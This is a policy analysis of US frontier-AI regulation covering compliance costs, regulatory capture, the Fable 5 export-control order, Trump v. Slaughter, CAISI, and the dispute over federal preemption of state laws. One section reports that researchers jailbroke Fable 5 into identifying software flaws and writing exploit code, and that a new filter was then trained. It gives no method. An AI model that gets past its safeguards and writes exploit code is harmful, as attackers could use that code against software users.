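Paperwork is unlikely to stop a new company. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that during training, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. If compliance requires ten people who cost $500,000 each, it adds $5 million a year, or less than 4 percent of the cost of the training run. That is 10 percent of revenue for a new company that brings in $50 million, and 0.025 percent for a developer that brings in $20 billion.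 The burden is very unequal, but a company that can raise $140 million for a single training run can probably raise another $5 million.

Delay could hurt much more. If the company spends $30 million a month on staff and computers, a two-month review costs it $60 million. A large developer can keep selling its previous model during the review, but the new company may have nothing else to sell. Reviews before release, such as the one in the American AI Security Act, are therefore the most likely to keep competitors out, unless Congress exempts small companies or officials test their models early and at public expense. An exemption would be risky, because a model that can break into a power company's systems is just as dangerous when a small company develops it.

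One of the experts thought in 2024 that AI companies weren't yet seeking barriers to entry because they hadn't built a successful business. That is no longer a good reason. OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center, so they have a great deal to protect. But their main competitors are now each other, Google, Meta and xAI, all of which can afford to comply with regulation. A developer that wanted to use regulation against those companies would try to turn its own practices into law. The former congressional staffer thought this was one reason large companies sometimes ask for rules.

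### When companies ask for rules that would bind them

Some requests, such as Anthropic's proposal to have an agency assign evaluators at random, seem to go against a company's interests. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic would also let federal law override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strict as its own proposal. A company that only wanted weak rules wouldn't ask for either.

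Experts told Wei and colleagues that some companies support rules because they sincerely care about safety, while others do so when a competitor's behaviour is unpopular. Michael Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, argues that industries ask to join the discussion so that they can weaken the resulting rules. He recalls that in 2022 the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress to put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in charge of digital assets. That agency was underfunded and already overworked, whereas the alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency.

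Hiltzik suspects something similar in OpenAI's plan to make CAISI the main federal body for frontier AI. He notes that virtually every AI company belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Membership of a large consortium is weak evidence of control, and OpenAI also asked Congress to give CAISI more money, which a company seeking a feeble regulator would be unlikely to do. The stronger evidence for his view is that CAISI could not block a release under OpenAI's plan.

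A firm's policy request is easier to understand one part at a time. Anthropic's proposal for random assignment would put the company at some disadvantage, while its suggestion that lawmakers could stop the agency from acting on the agency's own assessment of risk would protect the company. Both appear in the same framework, so it is incomplete to say only that Anthropic wants regulation or only that it wants to control its regulator.

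### Which rule-writers are most exposed

All the bodies that could write the standards are open to influence, but in different ways. The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured this.

| Channel | Government agency | Industry body | Private verifier | Developer's own board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Medium: other groups can propose rules | High: members help draft them | Medium: government sets the goal | High: managers bring the proposals |
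| Controlling information | High, unless it has its own testers | Medium: rivals' engineers know the subject | Medium: depends on legal access | High: directors rely on staff |
| Lobbying and money | High: elections and budgets | High: members vote and pay | High: clients can leave | High: the company pays directors |
| Influence over research | Medium | Medium | High: it needs the same few experts | Low: it commissions little research |
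| Hiring | High: industry pays more | High: staff move between members | High: developers are likely employers | Low: directors already serve the company |

The developer's board gets two low ratings only because the company doesn't need to influence people who already work in its interest. An industry body has an advantage over an agency on technical facts because an engineer from one developer can often tell when another developer's explanation makes no sense. That advantage disappears when all the members want the same lenient rule.

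Firms can pressure a government agency through elected politicians, a risk the other three mostly avoid. A super PAC can threaten the legislators who set the agency's budget without contacting the agency. But an agency has protections that private bodies usually lack. Courts can review its decisions, it normally has to let the public comment on its rules, and journalists can request its records.

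### What could reduce capture

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it has already helped. Outsiders could calculate how much the two networks spent on Bores only because federal law makes super PACs report their spending. But disclosure doesn't reveal donors who give through secretive nonprofits, and it shows who met an official but not what changed afterwards. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would be enough. The Campaign Legal Center also wants stricter rules to keep super PACs independent of candidates and, ultimately, an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires, which would mean overturning Supreme Court decisions.

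A cooling-off period bars officials from working for the companies they regulated for a set time after they leave government. It makes an implicit job offer less tempting, but it also makes it harder for governments to hire. An engineer who could earn $1 million a year in industry might lose close to $2 million under a two-year ban. A narrower rule could let former officials do technical work immediately but stop them from lobbying their old agency or handling any case they had worked on. That rule would have to be enforced, though, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest.

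Wei and colleagues recommend public computing resources for academics and more money for technical experts in government and civil society. Such independent funding is probably the most useful remedy on the list, because it weakens several channels of industry influence, over research as well as regulators. An agency with its own testers is harder to mislead and less dependent on the industry's choice of topics. Moss and Carpenter describe a comparison of American agencies in which three public health agencies had kept some independence from the industries they regulated, partly by building their own scientific expertise. The bureau that regulates gun dealers had been much less independent.

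Public-interest seats put consumer groups or independent experts on the body that writes the rules. Moss and Carpenter summarise research finding that these seats work better when the representatives have technical expertise and agree on their goals. A representative with no staff will struggle to contest a test design against engineers from several developers. Timing also matters. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that the stage before drafting may be the most important, because it fixes the shape of the law.

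Developers' staff can still take part under suitable limits. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that groups of government evaluators and outside experts respond to dangerous findings inside AI companies. Developers' engineers would join in rotation and withdraw from cases where they had a conflict of interest.

Finally, the law can require an agency to publish its reasons, answer public comments and defend its decision in court. Suppose NIST proposed a hacking test with a generous time limit, then met with three developers and shortened the limit. The hypothetical developer's model would score 46 percent instead of 64. If NIST had to explain the change, an outside expert could run both versions of the test and show a judge that the shorter one missed a real danger.

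This works much less well when an agency does nothing. If developers persuaded NIST not to propose a test, there might be no decision to challenge. In Moss and Carpenter's book, the legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that the White House office that reviews federal rules should also examine agencies' failures to act. That would help with corrosive capture, but only if the White House wants the agency to act.

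## Which government writes the rules, and how far politics controls it

A government can resist companies' lobbying and still write bad safety rules, because politicians have aims of their own. An administration might approve models from companies that support it and delay models from its critics. It might also loosen a standard so that American companies can release models before Chinese companies do.

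A government might also tolerate a dangerous ability because its armed forces want it. The version of the FRONTIER Act published by the U.S. House of Representatives excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a verifier could ignore the risks of an agency using a model to attack foreign networks. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review models, and the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Its staff know a great deal about hacking, but they might want to keep a model's best attacks for their own use.

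Politics can also make rules unstable. In the economic model from the section on government standards, a safety level of 0.5 costs society $75 million in total. Suppose one administration requires 0.9 and the next drops the rule, so the developer goes back to 0.1. The average level is 0.5, but the cost under each administration is $91 million, the same as having no rule. A steady rule of 0.3 would cost $79 million.

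Supporters of government standards reply that voters and judges can correct a government. People put at risk by a developer's lax threshold can't vote out its board, and they usually can't sue until something has gone wrong. But elections come years apart and lawsuits are slow, so a government can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it.

### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government put both under export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreigners. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known time the US had used export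 controls for such a purpose.

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Officials had described a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, but only verbally. Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

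Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to the company, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models.

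Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. It presented these promises as partly an extension of existing cooperation. But a company can't easily refuse officials when its newest product depends on their permission. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

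The government acted quickly, which would have been valuable if the jailbreak had been serious. But Anthropic couldn't have known in advance that Fable 5 would fail, because no published standard covered this kind of jailbreak. Fixing the fault didn't guarantee the model's return either, since officials had never said what would be enough.

There is much less evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Most of the known details come from Anthropic, which has an interest in making the order look unreasonable, and officials may have had secret evidence. Because officials gave so few reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was motivated by politics or caution.

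Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) similarly criticises officials for using laws that don't fit the problem and neglecting due process.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from presidents by putting agencies under several commissioners with fixed terms. The president can dismiss these commissioners only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The FTC worked this way for decades. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging misconduct. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace officials Trump saw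 as liberal with loyalists.

On 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Constitution lets a president fire FTC commissioners at will. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from being fired this way. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the people.

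This is awkward for people who want a regulator that is both democratic and independent. They object to developers' standards because voters can't remove the people who write them, and Roberts makes the same objection to commissioners whom an elected president can't dismiss. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling unsettles more than a century of law and practice.

The ruling probably covers any agency that could enforce AI safety standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court considers executive power to include writing binding rules for private parties, judging cases against them, and suing them in federal court. An agency that sets thresholds or fines developers would use at least one of these powers.

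The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld protections for Fed governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling that the administration hadn't let the governor argue her case. A new AI agency would have no comparable history.

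Congress might still be able to stop a president from firing the officials of a body that only tests models. The Court left open whether a president must be able to remove officials who exercise no executive power, and officials who publish test results without giving anyone orders might fall into that category. Under such a law, the president could ignore the findings but couldn't fire the testers for publishing them. No court has approved this arrangement for AI.

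The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a bare majority, before a commission can act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes and the president's party held three seats, the president's allies would need a vote from the other party. The president could fire the other two members, but then the commission couldn't act until the Senate approved replacements. The four-vote rule would stop a president from using the commission against a company, but it would also help a president who wanted no rules.

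### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 without a law that fixed its purpose, so the Trump administration could change that purpose without asking Congress. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for regulation and censorship. He also gave the center the job of opposing burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

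CAISI kept testing American models for national security risks, so the change was smaller than the new name suggests. But an administration that can rewrite a testing body's purpose can also decide what the body looks for and whether anyone sees the results. (Britain dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name in 2025 too, in favour of "Security", and has kept increasing its budget.)

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. A future president could not then have abolished it without Congress, but the secretary could still have chosen a director who asked few difficult questions.

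The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules and licenses the verifiers. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary about an emergency order but could ignore the advice.

This gives one politician great power over companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The investigation hasn't established that they did, but a secretary with so much discretion will face such questions whenever a decision helps a particular company.

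### Safeguards against political misuse

The table compares the Fable 5 order with the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July.

| Safeguard | Fable 5 order | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | No specific details in the letter, according to Anthropic | Required for a final emergency order |
| Expiry date | None known; the government lifted the controls after 18 days | At most 135 days without a fresh finding |
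| Judicial review | Limited | Expedited hearing, then a federal court |
| Protected term for the official in charge | None | None |
| Public comment | None | Required for regulations, but not for emergency orders |

Written findings make it harder to treat companies differently. Suppose the hypothetical developer's model scores 64 percent on a break-in test when given enough time, and its chief executive has criticised the president. The commerce secretary suspends the model but lets a friendlier rival release one that scores 66. If the secretary has to publish the reason for the suspension, the company doesn't have to guess it and can ask a judge why the same reason didn't apply to the rival.

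The FRONTIER Act also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the secretary has published assessment methods. A secretary who wants more freedom therefore has a reason not to publish them.

An expiry date makes the secretary justify the restriction again, and under the Act the secretary couldn't keep issuing provisional orders on the same facts. But 135 days is long enough for a developer's customers to move to a rival.

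Judicial review is the strongest protection on the list, because judges don't depend on the secretary for their jobs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. But the secretary would also decide the outcome, so the company wouldn't get a neutral decision until it reached the federal court in Washington. Even then, judges tend to defer to the government on national security. For export controls, a 2018 law largely removes the ordinary right to challenge an agency's decision in court, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

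A fixed term protects an official much less after *Slaughter*, since the president can end it early. Congress can still require an agency to publish a draft and respond to public criticism. That process works well for thresholds and test methods, which officials can settle months ahead, but it is too slow for an emergency. Emergency orders leave less room for politics when officials have settled more in advance.

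The Act might not have prevented the Fable 5 order, though. It limits the use of other laws only when a restriction is based on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still have used export controls by arguing that they were keeping advanced technology from foreigners.

### Washington against the states

State laws offer another protection, because they can remain in force when a president weakens federal standards. The Trump administration wants to override most of them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year pause on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

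Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also threatened some states' federal broadband money. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* notes that the White House would still have preserved some state powers.

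There is a good democratic argument for one national standard. A dangerous model can harm people in every state, but voters in Ohio have no say in the California law that binds most leading developers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a national framework based on risk. Companies also object to different rules in different states. That objection is fairly weak for frontier safety today, because New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law, but it would be stronger if twenty more states wrote their own tests.

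State legislators in both parties object to preemption. On 16 June, 203 of them (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to drop the three-year preemption from the Great American AI Act draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

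The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause. States couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and verification, or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and enforce general laws such as those on fraud. The word "new" could cause a dispute over whether the clause covers laws already in force, although Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

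State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, but a state's case against a developer would have to stop if the US attorney general later sued over the same violations. The state's case could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A US attorney general who wanted to protect the developer could file a case and settle it cheaply.

Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would replace the ceiling with a floor, so federal law would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, would also reject a ceiling.

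Courts would still have to decide which law is weaker. Suppose a federal law gives developers seven days to report an incident and covers near misses, while a state law allows three days but covers only incidents that cause harm. Each law is stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid much of this problem by telling courts to compare individual duties instead of whole laws.

OpenAI has promoted "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws first and Congress then turns them into a national standard. This lets Congress learn from laws that states have already tried. But developers helped shape those laws, so a national version that overrode state laws could preserve the developers' control over thresholds and prevent any state from removing it.

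### The gap between state and federal rules

The gap in protection that Fatima Faisal Khan feared under OpenAI's plan for CAISI could also open under the FRONTIER Act. If the bill became law in March 2027 and its preemption clause took effect immediately, California's requirement for a safety framework would lapse then, but large developers wouldn't need a federal one until March 2028. The federal verifiers would start even later.

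Congress could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. California's framework rule would then last until March 2028, and Illinois could keep its annual audit until a federal audit replaced it. If the Commerce Department missed a deadline or a court struck down its rules, the state duty would remain. Companies would have to follow two sets of rules for a time, but they already have the staff and documents to comply with the state ones.

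### Congress after the November elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January, they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, but passing a law is harder. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

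Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, Democrats probably can't create a strong regulator without his consent, and he can't get Congress to override state laws without their support. Either side might accept a compromise, such as a federal floor with a modest emergency power. Leaders could also attach such a compromise to a bill the president wants to sign, as members of both parties are trying to do with limits on chip exports in the annual defence bill.

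Crowell & Moring see bipartisan interest in frontier AI safety but expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner. Doing so might produce a stronger bill but would make a veto harder to override.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends on 3 January. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

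*Slaughter* makes the veto more important. Once Congress gives an agency power over AI, a president controls the officials who exercise that power. In a separate opinion in the case, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto any attempt to take such power back. Congress should therefore put limits on the agency's power in the original law, because adding them later might require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

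States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, is moving to Congress, where he wants safety standards with independent verification and fines. Until a federal law passes, developers will have to follow the state laws already in force. A president can still restrict a model under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.
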